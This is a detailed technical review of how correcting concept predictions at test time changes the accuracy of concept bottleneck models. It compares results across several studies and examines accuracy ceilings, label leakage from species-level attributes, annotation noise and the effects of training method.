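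The researchers used ChatGPT to enlarge both the data and the concept list by suggesting more concepts and filling in missing values. Because these machine labels contain mistakes, they trained on blended pairs of examples, averaging each pair's internal representations, concept values and labels with the same weights, which weakened the effect of any single wrong label. They corrected models built on BERT and GPT-2, language models from 2018 and 2019. Before correction, the BERT version predicted 70.6% of the sentiment levels correctly and the GPT-2 version 65.5%. Standard versions without concepts reached 71.8% and 67.3%, so the bottleneck lowered accuracy by less than two points.

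In the 2023 results, accuracy rose substantially as an oracle corrected more aspects and fell as the researchers set more aspects at random. Two wrong aspects did little damage to models trained on blended examples, but accuracy declined faster in models trained without them.

The gain is surprising because the BERT version already predicted 94% of the concept values correctly, which leaves an oracle few mistakes to fix. Some of the improvement may come from the percentile rule, which also changes the scores of concepts the model already predicted correctly. For example, it turns a mildly positive food score into a strongly positive one, which may be enough to move a borderline review to the right level.

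The oracle is also less reliable here than on the knee X-rays, because ChatGPT supplied some of the recorded values. Even when they are all correct, the recorded aspects probably don't determine the label, since two reviewers with the same opinion of the food, service and ambiance can still give different overall ratings.

### ImageNet, with concepts that no person labelled

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* uses other models to list and label the concepts in ImageNet, because nobody has marked the attributes of every photograph by hand. GPT-3.5 proposed concepts for each class, 4,751 in total for ImageNet and 370 for the birds, and an object detector marked which of them appear in each photograph. As on the birds, the correction adds a fixed amount to the score of every concept the detector marked as present.

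On the 50,000 test photographs, this raised accuracy from 81.74% to 87.06%. It fixed 41% of the wrong predictions (about 3,750) and made 2.7% of the right ones wrong (about 1,100), for a net gain of 2,660. The true class was among the model's five best guesses for 97.3% of photographs, up from 94.9%.

The researchers tried several ways of editing the scores, and the choice made more difference than the correction itself:

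| Edit to the concept scores | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| Small boost to the concepts marked present | 87.1% | 83.2% |
| Boost twice as large | 84.7% | 77.2% |
| Boost four times as large | 77.3% | 71.7% |
| Set all unmarked concepts to zero | 50.7% | 52.5% |
| Replace every score with 0 or 1 | 49.4% | 58.6% |
| Small boost to mismatched concepts | 81.1% | 53.5% |

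Replacing every score with the recorded 0 or 1 is the closest equivalent to a full correction in an ordinary bottleneck model, and on ImageNet it lowered accuracy by about 32 points. One likely cause is that the label predictor works with graded scores, and the replacement removes that detail. Another is that the detector misses many concepts, so a recorded 0 often means that nobody checked. When people looked at a sample of concepts that the model scored highly but the detector had not searched for, 73% were visible. The recorded 1s are more reliable, since the same check confirmed 91% of them. The small boost uses only the 1s, which helps explain why it works. Its strength was the best of three tried on the same photographs, so a helper who had to choose the strength beforehand might gain less.

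The last row of the table is the control with shuffled labels, where accuracy was 81.08% on ImageNet and 53.54% on the birds. The researchers report that the matched boosts beat the shuffled ones by 6.0 and 29.6 points, respectively. Each margin combines the gain from matched boosts with the loss from shuffled ones. On the birds, matched boosts added 6.7 points and shuffled ones removed 22.9. On ImageNet, matched boosts added 5.3 points and shuffled ones removed only 0.7. The loss may be smaller on ImageNet because of the concept lists. A random concept from the list of 370 bird features is likely to fit some other bird, while a random one from ImageNet's list of 4,751 is more likely to be irrelevant to every class the model scores highly.

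The control doesn't show that the gain comes from better information about the photograph, because shuffling the labels also destroys the information they carry about the answer. For the training labels, the detector searched each photograph only for the concepts on its true class's list, so every concept marked as present came from the right answer's list. The test labels seem to have been made the same way. In a separate check on ImageNet, deleting every concept that the detector had not searched for, without correcting any of the others, raised accuracy from 81.9% to 86.5%, nearly as much as the boost did.

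### Captions, with a concept from the true class

Corrections in *Caption Bottleneck Models* give a more direct hint by adding a phrase from the true class to each caption. As on the birds, the test covers only the 20 classes that the model misidentified most often. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8% on Flowers-102, which covers 102 kinds of flower, and from 62.3% to 75.2% on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs of 100 kinds of object. Including the birds, the gains range from 12.2 to 13.8 points.

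The way the researchers chose the phrase makes the hint stronger. They took training captions that the model had classified correctly, deleted one phrase at a time and measured how far the score of the right class fell. The top-ranked phrase for a class is the one whose deletion lowered that score the most in total. Adding it to a caption therefore gives the classifier evidence already known to raise its score for the right class. The result shows that the classifier responds predictably to its own key phrases.

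The restriction to the hardest classes also makes the gains look larger. Twenty classes are a fifth of CIFAR-100, so a gain of 13 points on them amounts to about 2.6 points over the whole test set. The gain on the 20 bird species, a tenth of the total, amounts to about 1.4 points.

### The results side by side

The table lists the benchmarks, including the knee and bird results from 2020 and 2023 for comparison. When a study gives only a plot, the entry describes the change in words.

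| Task and study | Label | Concepts | Before correction | After a few corrections | After full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues | arthritis grade, 0 to 3 | 10 graded findings | typical error 0.42 to 0.44 grades | about 0.3 after two | lowest error with independent training |
| Birds, Koh and colleagues; Shin and colleagues | 200 species | 112 attributes | 76% to 80% (Koh) | error halved after 12, most uncertain first (Shin) | 100% (Shin) |
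| Faces, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | 256 combinations of 8 attributes | 6 of the 8 | 24% to 31% | embedding model rises most | embedding model far ahead, plain models mildly better |
| Animals, Huang and colleagues | 50 animals | attributes of each animal | 75% to 77% | rises | plain model gains most |
| Reviews, *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* | overall sentiment, up to 5 | aspects such as food and service | 66% to 71% | rises | substantially higher |
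| ImageNet, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* | 1,000 objects | 4,751 machine-made | 81.7% | not applicable | 87.1%, all marked concepts boosted |
| Birds, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* | 200 species | 370 machine-made | 76.5% | not applicable | 83.2%, all marked concepts boosted |
| Flowers, *Caption Bottleneck Models* | 20 hardest of 102 | phrases in captions | 60.6% | 72.8% after one | not applicable |
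| CIFAR-100, *Caption Bottleneck Models* | 20 hardest of 100 | phrases in captions | 62.3% | 75.2% after one | not applicable |
| Birds, *Caption Bottleneck Models* | 20 hardest of 200 | phrases in captions | 41.7% | 55.5% after one | not applicable |

The last five rows have exact figures, with raw gains of 5 to 14 points. The gains look more alike when measured as the share of the initial errors that correction removed. That share is 29% on ImageNet and 28% on the birds with boosted concepts. With added phrases, it is 31% on the flowers, 34% on CIFAR-100 and 24% on the birds. In all five cases, however, the corrected values depended on the true class, either through the phrase itself or, it seems, through the list that the detector searched. The knee figures rest on findings that a radiologist can read from the X-ray without being told the grade, so their drop of about a quarter in typical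 error after two corrections is closer to what a person using such a model could expect.

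## Why do some tasks gain far more than others?

In Shin and colleagues' 2023 experiments, correcting every concept reduced the error on bird images to 0%, but the error on a set of skin-disease images stayed around 29%. Correction improves accuracy a lot when the model initially makes many label mistakes and few of them remain once every concept is right.

### The best accuracy that the concepts allow

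The gain from full correction is the error on predicted concepts minus the error on true concepts:

$$\text{gain} = \text{Err}\big(f(\hat c)\big) - \text{Err}\big(f(c)\big)$$

Here $\text{Err}$ is the share of wrong labels. The second term has a lower limit that no training method can beat. As in the face task with two withheld attributes, a label predictor that receives only the true concept values can do no better than name the most common label for each list of values. That leaves the error

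$$\varepsilon^* = 1 - \mathbb{E}_c\Big[\max_y P(y \mid c)\Big]$$

The gain therefore can't exceed $\text{Err}(f(\hat c)) - \varepsilon^*$. The corresponding accuracy, $1 - \varepsilon^*$, is the ceiling of the task.

Suppose the lowest error achievable from the true concepts is 13%. A model that starts at 25% error can gain at most 12 points of accuracy from full correction. A model that starts at 10% error must lose at least 3 points from full correction if its label predictor receives only the concepts. A model can start below 13% because soft and logit concepts may leak information about the label, which full correction overwrites.

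The limit also holds for logit concepts under the percentile rule, since the replacement value depends only on the true concept. It doesn't hold for concept embeddings, whose vectors differ from image to image, or for models with a residual path. Missing concepts can make corrections harmful there too. The limit applies only when every concept is corrected, because after a partial correction the remaining predicted concepts may still contain extra information.

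A model can also end below the ceiling because its label predictor learned a poor rule. The gain is then smaller by that shortfall.

### Changing one property of the data at a time

Real datasets differ in many ways at once, so Shin and colleagues generated artificial ones with 100 classes and 100 yes-or-no concepts. They drew a random concept list for each pair of classes, with about 80% of the concepts absent, as on the birds. They then flipped one concept for one class of the pair and a different concept for the other. The two classes therefore differ in only two concepts, like two similar species of bird. Each input is the concept list multiplied by a fixed random matrix, plus random noise:

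$$x = W_x\, c + z$$

Three causal graphs (diagrams of what causes what) describe three versions of this recipe. The first varies the amount of noise added to the input, the second removes from the bottleneck some concepts that help determine the class, and the third lets concept values vary within a class. In each case, the researchers corrected the most uncertain concept first.

Input noise made the concepts harder to predict. At the lowest noise level (0.1), the error was close to zero before any correction, so there was almost nothing to gain. At a moderate level (0.5), two corrections halved the error. At the highest level (2.0), the error started higher and took 17 corrections to halve. Noise doesn't change the true concepts, so the maximum accuracy stays at 100%. Noisy tasks therefore have the most to gain, but a person has to make many more corrections to achieve it.

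Hidden concepts limit how much accuracy correction can recover. Correction brought the error to zero when no concepts were hidden, but left about 13% when half were. Two concepts separate each pair of classes, so the label becomes ambiguous only when both are hidden. With half of the 100 concepts hidden, the chance of this is 50/100 × 49/99, or about one quarter. The best guess between the two classes is then wrong half the time, so the lowest error any label predictor could reach is about 12%. The models came close to this limit. By the same arithmetic, hiding a quarter of the concepts would leave an error of only about 3%.

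Concept values that varied within a class raised both the starting and the final error. Shin and colleagues created this variation by flipping each value with a set probability. At a probability of 10%, both of the values that distinguish a pair of classes flip for 1% of inputs, which then look like the other class. Exactly one flips for 18% of inputs, which makes the two classes equally likely. The lowest possible error is therefore about 10%, even when the helper enters every value correctly. The bird data avoid this problem only because every bird of a species has the same recorded attributes.

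The skin images may suffer from both missing and variable concepts. Shin and colleagues used 22 concepts to separate benign from malignant conditions, and they suspect that the limited concept list is partly why corrections helped so little. The 29% error rate is an average over the two classes, so random guessing would score 50%. Some of that error may come from the label predictor, so the true accuracy ceiling may be higher than 71%.

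### Measured ceilings

Espinosa Zarlenga calls a concept set complete if the image gives almost no further information about the label once the concepts are known, meaning that the mutual information $I(Y; X \mid C)$ is close to zero. A complete set can still allow some error, for example if the label is noisy. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that most real concept sets are incomplete, because concept labels are expensive and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a task will need. For example, a model may have to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales.

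*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) estimates the highest accuracy possible on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories, by training a simple classifier on true concepts. The paper's shorter list has eight concepts, which sort the pictures into six categories such as tops and shoes. T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all count as tops, so the list can't separate them. Because the ten kinds are equally common, a model that knows only the category can get one kind right in each, or 60% of the pictures. The classifier reached exactly that accuracy, and adding three concepts about the season raised it to 100%.

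Marcou and colleagues made the same measurement on birds and animals, with full concept lists and deliberately shortened ones. The table's last column is the ceiling minus the accuracy before correction, which is the most that full correction could add to that model. Kalampalikis and colleagues used a plain model with soft concepts, and Marcou and colleagues used one with hard concepts.

| Task and study | Concepts | Accuracy on true concepts | Before correction | Largest possible gain |
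|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, Kalampalikis and colleagues | 8 | 60.0% | 91.2% | −31.2 |
| Clothing, Kalampalikis and colleagues | 11 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
| Faces (smiling or not), Kalampalikis and colleagues | 7 | 84.5% | 79.3% | 5.2 |
| Birds, Kalampalikis and colleagues | 112 | 100% | 73.8% | 26.2 |
| Birds, Marcou and colleagues | 112 | 100% | 69.6% | 30.4 |
| Birds, Marcou and colleagues | 22 | 84.9% | 47.9% | 37.0 |
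| Animals, Marcou and colleagues | 85 | 100% | 92.3% | 7.7 |
| Animals, Marcou and colleagues | 9 | 76.2% | 68.2% | 8.0 |

The clothing model with eight concepts starts 31 points above its ceiling, so correcting its concepts had to lower its accuracy. When Kalampalikis and colleagues did this, accuracy fell to 60%. Two other models in their comparison, both with hard concepts, started at 52.3% and 57.7%, so full correction could add at most 8 points to the first and 2 to the second.

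Birds and animals both have a ceiling of 100% with the full lists, but birds have four times as much to gain only because the animal model already names 92% of the animals correctly.

Shortening the concept list lowers accuracy after correction, but it doesn't always reduce the possible gain. Removing 90 of the 112 bird attributes lowered the ceiling by 15 points and the starting accuracy by 22, so correction could recover more than before. On the animals, the two fell by almost the same amount, so the possible gain barely changed.

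All these ceilings come from linear classifiers, which may be less accurate than the best possible classifier. This should matter little for the bird and animal lists, since a linear layer can in principle separate any two species whose lists differ. The true ceiling for the faces could be higher than 84.5%, because their concepts vary from one photograph to the next and may interact.

A model's accuracy before correction doesn't show how accurate it can become with correction. Parisini and colleagues trained soft-concept models on complete and incomplete concept sets. At a low concept weight, both were about equally accurate because leakage made up for the missing concepts. Accuracy fell on the incomplete sets only when the weight was high. Finding out whether correction can help therefore requires first testing a label predictor on true concepts.

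### Redundant concepts

Some concepts repeat information that others provide. In Espinosa Zarlenga's example, a black animal is also dark in colour. Correcting a redundant concept adds little, and evidence from both artificial and real data supports this.

Shin and colleagues varied how many of their artificial classes shared nearly the same concept list. When every class had its own random list, any two classes differed in roughly a third of the 100 concepts, and halving the error took 12 corrections. When classes came in groups of ten that differed in only two concepts, it took 5. If many concepts point to the same class, a model usually predicts the wrong class only when it gets several concepts wrong, so a single correction rarely fixes the prediction. If classes are nearly identical, correcting one concept that distinguishes them can be enough. The final error was higher for the larger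 groups. The true concepts still identify every class, so this extra error must come from the label predictor.

On the bird dataset, correcting whole groups of attributes was generally less effective than correcting the same number of single attributes, starting with the most uncertain. Once the model has the right value for "wing is red", the value for "wing is black" adds little information. This comparison is based on the number of attributes corrected, though, not the effort of entering them.

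In a Sudoku task, by contrast, no concept is redundant. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models to check completed boards through 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A board is valid only if all 27 hold, so one wrong concept is enough to reject a valid board. With sharp images, the model got 2.5% of the concepts wrong, and 25% of boards had at least one mistake. With blurred images, it got 7.7% of the concepts wrong, and 59% of boards had at least one mistake. The model is less likely to misjudge an invalid board that breaks several rules, because it still rejects the board if it misses one of them.

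### Whether the wrong concepts matter for the label

Skirzyński and colleagues also designed a task whose exact labelling rule is known, which makes it possible to work out what each concept is worth. The images show cartoon robots of two invented types, Glorps and Drents. The rule gives each robot a score:

$$\text{score} = 6n + 8p - 3k - 2e - 16.5$$

Here $n$ counts how many of five features the robot has (closed mouth, round body, round head, antennae and triangular ears). The variables $p$, $k$ and $e$ are each 1 if the robot has pointy feet, knees and elbows respectively, and 0 otherwise. Robots with a positive score are nearly always Glorps and the rest are nearly always Drents. There is real doubt only at scores of 0.5 or −0.5, where 11% of robots have the opposite label to the one the score predicts.

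The concept list leaves out only elbows, which have the smallest weight but decide close cases. A robot with three of the five features, flat feet and no knees scores 1.5 if it has no elbows and −0.5 if it does. Robots of this type and its mirror image (two features, pointy feet and knees) make up 16% of all possible robots, and for them the best guess from the listed concepts is right only 55% of the time. If every combination of parts is equally common, this limits accuracy to about 93%. A model that also included elbows as a concept could reach 99%.

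The model gets knees wrong more often than any other concept. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and at that size the concept predictor does no better than chance on knees. Knees can change the answer for the 31% of robots that have either three features and flat feet or two features and pointy feet. If the model guesses at random on knees and gets everything else right, it mislabels half of these robots, and its overall accuracy is about 84%.

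| What the label predictor receives | Worked out from the rule | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Seven concepts, with knees guessed at random | 84% | 84.5% (before correction) |
| Seven true concepts | 93% | 92.0% (after correction) |
| True concepts, but only six of the ten foot shapes | 87% | 85.7% (after correction) |

The measured figures come from a plain bottleneck model. The helper chose only robots whose label a correction was likely to change, and corrected every concept on them. Correcting at most one concept per robot produced nearly all of the gain, raising accuracy to 91.8%.

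The last row of the table shows the effect of a missing concept. In this version, the list names six specific foot shapes instead of the concept "pointy or flat", and 40% of the test robots have feet of some other shape. For them, no correction can give the model information about whether the feet are pointy. The best possible accuracy on these robots is about 77%, and the corrected model reached 77%. Correction still raised overall accuracy by 8.1 points, slightly more than the 7.5 points with the better list, because accuracy before correction was also lower.

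To test how much the gain depends on knees, Skirzyński and colleagues trained a version of the label predictor with zero weight on knees. Full correction then added only 1 to 2 points instead of about 8. Under the published rule, a model that ignores knees can reach about 91%, so knowing about them adds less than 2 points, while guessing at them lowers accuracy by about 7. Most of the original model's gain therefore came from fixing errors caused by relying on a concept it couldn't detect. The version that ignored knees was more accurate than the original before correction but less accurate after it.

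The knee concept also mattered most in tests with imperfect helpers. A simulated expert and a language model each gave the right value for about 80% of concepts, but the language model was right about knees only half the time. With at most one correction per robot, the expert raised accuracy to 88.6%, while the language model lowered it slightly to 83.9%. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped only the two helpers' answers about knees, accuracy was 84.0% with the expert and 88.5% with the language model. Swapping their answers on any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

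## Do the "true" values used for correction distort the reported gains?

The "true" values distort the reported gains on the bird photographs and may distort them on the knee X-rays. An oracle copies the values recorded in the dataset, and in both datasets researchers used the label to change or fill in some of those values. A correction can therefore give the label predictor information that a person could not get from the image.

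### One attribute list per species

The majority vote that Koh and colleagues applied to the bird attributes works as follows. Let $a_{n,i}$ be 1 if a crowdworker marked attribute $i$ as present on photograph $n$, and 0 otherwise. The recorded value for species $s$, which has $N_s$ photographs, is

$$m_i(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{n \in s} a_{n,i} > \frac{1}{2} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

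This value depends on the species but not on the photograph. When the oracle corrects attribute $i$ on a photograph of species $y$, it enters $m_i(y)$, so every correction gives information about the label. The full list of values identifies the species, but in principle eight well-chosen yes-or-no answers could separate 200 species, because $2^8 = 256$.

A person looking at the photograph would often give answers that differ from the species-level values. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* reports that these values match the marks on individual photographs for only about 82% of attributes, so about 20 of the 112 attributes differ per photograph. The concept predictors of Koh and colleagues differ from the species-level values on fewer than four. If the original crowdworkers had corrected every attribute from what they saw, they would have removed about four differences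 from the species-level values and added about 20.

Some of those 20 are crowdworkers' mistakes, and in those cases the majority value is probably closer to the truth. But agreement rose only to 84% when the researchers kept just the marks that crowdworkers were certain about. Much of the disagreement arises because a branch or the bird's pose hides the part in question, or because the bird differs from most of its species in sex or plumage.

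Shin and colleagues tested correction without the majority vote in 2023. They trained bird models on each photograph's own concept labels and gave them a larger label predictor that could learn more complex patterns. Correcting concepts in random order or in order of uncertainty then raised the error. Even when they started with the concepts the model had most wrong, the error fell less than with majority voting and began to rise again after about ten corrections.

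In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, a joint bottleneck model trained on the per-photograph marks identified 58.2% of the birds. Only roughly 37% can be identified from the marks alone, so fully correcting the model's concepts to match them would probably lower its accuracy. The climb to 100% on the bird curve therefore depends on using majority-vote values for the correction.

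The majority vote also mislabels unusual birds. In an example from Shin and colleagues, most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but a few have white ones. The vote records black underparts for all of them. If the model correctly predicts white for a white-bellied tern, the oracle changes the prediction to black, which helps the model name the species. A person who enters white, the colour in the photograph, can cause the model to name the wrong species. Benchmark accuracy can therefore rise because of a correction that is false for the bird in the photograph.

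Shin and colleagues describe a hypothetical case with higher stakes, in which a model predicts people's occupations from photographs, race is one of its concepts, and most physicians in the training data are white. After a majority vote, the model might recognise an Asian physician as a physician only if it first predicts that the person is white.

Species-level values also affect which part of the photograph the model relies on. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* tests this with a model that scores each attribute from one small patch of the image. When the model was trained on species-level values, the patch was near the correct part for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes. When it was trained on per-photograph marks, the figures were 59% and 46%. The head is a good guide to the species, and the species determines every other species-level value,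 so the model can get belly colour right without using the belly.

Corrections by real people could be less effective if a concept's score reflects something other than the concept. For example, if the score for "white belly" mostly reflects the shape of the head, the label predictor learns to treat it as general evidence about the species. A person who checks the belly then enters a value with a different meaning. The researchers ran no corrections, so they don't know how much this reduces accuracy.

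### Attributes of hidden body parts

A photograph may not show the wing or the tail at all. The bird dataset notes which attributes are visible in each photograph, and Koh and colleagues used these notes to make their corrections more realistic. In the main text they describe replacing a concept only if it is visible. In the appendix they describe setting every hidden attribute to 0, whatever the species list contains. The choice matters, as a black tern with hidden wings shows:

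| Value entered for "wing is black" | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1, from the species list | The label predictor receives a fact that nobody can see in the photograph |
| The model's own prediction | Nothing changes, and a wrong prediction stays wrong |
| 0 | The label predictor receives a false value, since black terns have black wings |

To isolate the effect of setting the attributes of hidden parts to 0, Shin and colleagues kept only the photographs on which the model had predicted every attribute correctly, so that a correction should change nothing. They then corrected the attributes one after another. The error kept rising and ended at more than seven times its starting value.

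The starting error in this test was low because the model already had every attribute right, so a sevenfold rise need not mean that it misidentified most birds. The error still clearly rose, because the zeros changed attributes that matched the species list into attributes that didn't. Koh and colleagues used the visibility notes only at test time, so their label predictors could not learn that a 0 could mean "hidden".

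Majority voting makes correction look better on the bird curve than it would with a person, while entering zeros for hidden parts makes it look worse. To reach 0% error after full correction, Shin and colleagues almost certainly had the oracle fill in hidden parts from the species list, because zeros would have left some birds misidentified. Curves from studies that treat hidden parts differently are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same model on the same photographs. Shin and colleagues advise against entering zeros for hidden parts. The restaurant-review models avoid the problem by having a separate value for "unknown".

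### Knee findings that nobody recorded

Each knee X-ray has its own concept values, so majority voting doesn't affect the knee results. The zeros that Koh and colleagues entered for patients who never reached grade 2 could distort the results. Radiologists assessed the joint space for everyone, so the zeros affect only the other eight concepts, which describe bone spurs and hardened bone.

These zeros probably carry information about the grade, though this is an inference from the recording rules that Koh and colleagues did not test. After they merged the two lowest grades, every X-ray from an unassessed patient has the label 0, and the eight concepts are 0 because of that grade. Suppose the model detects a faint spur on such a knee and predicts a spur grade of 0.6. The oracle replaces it with 0, which moves the predicted arthritis grade towards the correct label even if the spur is there.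 A radiologist who saw the spur and entered it would improve accuracy less, or not at all.

A recorded spur is informative for the same reason. It can appear only if the patient reached grade 2 in either knee at some visit, possibly years later. Two similar knees with the same faint spur can therefore have different recorded values, depending on how the disease later developed.

The effect may be small. People whose knees never reached grade 2 probably have few spurs, so most of the zeros may be correct. The label predictor also can't distinguish a zero that a radiologist recorded from one that a researcher filled in. The two joint-space concepts don't have this problem. Redrawing the knee curve using only patients whose findings radiologists had assessed could measure the effect.

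Koh and colleagues removed a similar source of hidden information by dropping the fractions from joint-space values such as 1.2 or 1.4. These fractions describe change between visits, which nobody can work out from a single X-ray.

The recorded values are also opinions, and most come from only one radiologist each. Only the joint space had two readers, and a third stepped in only if they disagreed about the direction of change between visits. The knee curve therefore shows what happens when the helper always agrees with the original readers. Another radiologist would sometimes enter different values, and the model has learned from the original readers' habits.

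### Errors in the training annotations

Mistakes in the concept labels can also damage the model before anyone corrects its predictions. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped each recorded attribute in the bird data with a fixed probability, trained models of the 2020 type on the altered data, and then corrected their concept predictions. The table shows the share of birds identified correctly.

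| Flipped labels | Before correction | 10 random corrections | 10 most uncertain concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 76.8% | 87.0% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 62.1% | 82.0% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 6.3% | 10.7% | 53.1% |

As noise increases, the gain from full correction grows from 25.5 points to 45.4 and then 49.1, but accuracy after correction falls. A large gain can therefore result from bad training labels. At 40% noise, the fully corrected model is less accurate than the clean model was before correction.

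The damage is severe partly because most bird attributes are absent. If 20% are truly present and each label flips with probability $\gamma$, the share of "present" labels that are right is

$$\frac{0.2\,(1-\gamma)}{0.2\,(1-\gamma) + 0.8\,\gamma}$$

which is 50% at $\gamma = 0.2$ and 27% at $\gamma = 0.4$. Correcting the concepts at test time repairs the inputs to the label predictor, but not the weights it learned. Park and colleagues traced those weights for one species, Le Conte's sparrow. At 40% noise, the attributes that had mattered most lost much of their weight, while irrelevant ones gained it.

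About 23% of the attributes lost more accuracy than average, including those that mattered most for identifying a species. At 20% noise, the model predicted these attributes correctly 66% of the time and the others 99% of the time. That explains why ten well-chosen corrections recovered so much more than ten random ones. Park and colleagues also trained the models with sharpness-aware minimization, a method that favours solutions whose error stays low when the network's weights change slightly. At 20% noise, this raised accuracy from 82.0% to 85.1% after ten corrections made in order of uncertainty.

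Real annotation errors cluster on hidden parts and similar colours, so random flips model them only roughly. In a more realistic test, Park and colleagues flipped concept labels only on photographs whose species label was also wrong, and uncertainty still helped identify the most damaged concepts. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) also tests flipped training labels, and reports that correction became much less effective for standard models on birds and faces. Models trained with a loss based on preference optimization generally responded better to correction at every noise level. The exception was a probabilistic model on the animal dataset, which gained more from correction, but its concept and label predictions were much less accurate beforehand.

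Park and colleagues also entered some wrong values during correction. Models trained on clean labels lost little accuracy from a few such errors, while models trained on noisy labels lost much more. The small loss with clean labels seems to conflict with the 25-point loss that Shin and colleagues measured for a single wrong attribute. However, Shin and colleagues grouped photographs by the model's own mistakes, and those photographs were probably harder in other ways too. A wrong value entered at random often affects an attribute that hardly matters for that bird.

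Even when the helper corrects every concept, its errors can remove much of the gain. In a version of the robot task with a sparser labelling rule, Skirzyński and colleagues found that perfect values raised the plain model's accuracy from 83.9% to 97.3%. Values from the simulated expert raised it to 90.6%, half the gain, and values from the language model to 87.5%, about a quarter.

### People in place of an oracle

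People also leave many wrong concepts unchanged, which an oracle never does. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 dermatology experts to diagnose skin conditions and 104 lay people to play blackjack with advice from a model. Participants' changes often made the concepts more accurate, but the model's label accuracy mostly stayed level or fell, except in blackjack with a deliberately weakened model. The groups were small, and the researchers classified about 60% of the changes as exploratory or made in doubt, not as clear corrections. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested 705 people and found that correctable concepts helped when the task was unfamiliar and the concepts were easy to see. Participants telling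 two sparrow species apart were right 73% of the time alone, 79% with the model's label and 83% when they could also change its concepts. Only the difference between 73% and 83% was statistically significant. People who did change concepts reached 86%, significantly more than with the label alone, though they may have been more motivated to begin with. When participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, a task with more subjective concepts, being able to change the concepts brought no significant gain over seeing the label alone (83% against 81%). The researchers had chosen sparrow photographs that showed every attribute and checked the recorded values by hand, yet participants changed only 33% of the wrong concepts, along with 5% of the right ones.

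## How does the way a model is trained change what correction gains?

Correction usually helps most when the label predictor has learned from true concept values, as it does in independent training. In Koh and colleagues' 2020 experiments, joint training gave the most accurate bird model before correction, but correction did not improve it. Correction can even make a joint model less accurate if training puts too little weight on the concepts. Replacing some predicted concept values with true ones during training makes correction help much more in models with concept embeddings, but it makes little difference in plain models.

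### Learning from one kind of value and receiving another

A label predictor receives predicted concepts until someone corrects them, and true values after that. Independent training uses only true values, so the predictor's inputs don't match its training data before any concepts are corrected. Sequential and joint training use only predicted concepts, so the mismatch comes after all of them are corrected.

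An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the label is the sum of two unrelated concepts, $y = c_1 + c_2$, and each concept varies around zero with a variance of 1. The concept predictor gets $c_1$ exactly right. Its value for $c_2$ is the true value plus random error, also with a variance of 1. Independent training finds the true rule, with a weight of 1 on each concept. Sequential training looks for the weight on $\hat c_2$ that gives the smallest squared error on predicted values:

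$$w = \frac{\text{Cov}(y, \hat c_2)}{\text{Var}(\hat c_2)} = \frac{1}{1+1} = 0.5$$

It halves the weight because half of the variation in $\hat c_2$ is noise.

| Training | Weight on $c_2$ | Typical error before correction | Typical error after correcting $c_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Sequential | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Sequential training gives better accuracy before correction because the label predictor learns to put less weight on an unreliable concept. The predictor still gives that concept only half weight when a person supplies the true value.

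The mismatch depends on how well calibrated the concept predictor is. If it halved its noisy value for $c_2$, which is the best estimate it could give, both methods would learn a weight of 1 and their curves would be identical. Real concept predictors are often less well calibrated. For the birds, Koh and colleagues weighted errors on present attributes more heavily in training, because about nine attributes are absent for every one present. With a ninefold weight, the score that minimizes the training loss for an attribute with a 10% chance of being present is $0.9/(0.9+0.9)$, or 50%. A label predictor trained on zeros and ones would treat that score as much stronger evidence than it is.

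### Independent, sequential and joint training

The knee curves cross as they do in the example. The independent model started slightly behind the other two and finished ahead of them once the oracle had corrected all ten findings. Koh and colleagues attribute the reversal to the mismatch between predicted and true values. The difference before correction is weak evidence for this explanation, since it is smaller than the independent model's variation between training runs.

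The independent bird model also gained the most from correction. Before correction, it was as accurate as the sequential one, so independent training didn't cause the expected loss of accuracy. The joint model started out much more accurate, but correction did not improve it. Its concept predictions were also the most accurate, with 3.1% of attributes wrong against 3.4% for the other two, so accurate concept predictions don't guarantee that correction will help.

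The bird models differed in the scale of their concept inputs as well as in how they were trained. The independent model learned from zeros and ones, while the sequential and joint models received logits, which the oracle corrected with the percentile rule. Koh and colleagues suspected that this makeshift rule was part of the problem, and a joint model that passed on probabilities responded better to correction. In the knee models, predicted and true findings share a scale, so the knee result is the cleaner test of the mismatch.

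Shin and colleagues repeated the bird comparison in 2023 with the same image network and training settings. Independently trained models again generally gained the most from correction, and they gave the same reason. The training method also affected which order of correction worked. In sequential and joint models, starting with the concept whose true value should most reduce the model's uncertainty about the label did worse than correcting concepts in random order. Even starting with the concepts with the largest prediction errors may not be best for a joint model, because its label predictor never learned from true values and may not respond to them as expected.

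On the skin-disease images, whether correction helped depended on the training method. Correction raised the error of the sequential and joint models, whatever order Shin and colleagues corrected the concepts in. It didn't help the joint models at any of the concept weights they tried (0.01, 0.1, 1 and 5). The joint model already had a low error before correction, which fits their suspicion that its predicted concepts carried information about the diagnosis that the true values lack.

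Results for sequential training are less consistent. In the 2022 bird experiments of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, correction worked well for the plain soft-concept models except the sequential one. In Koh and colleagues' study, it was instead the joint model, which passed on logits, that failed to improve. In both studies, independent training did well when the concepts determined the species.

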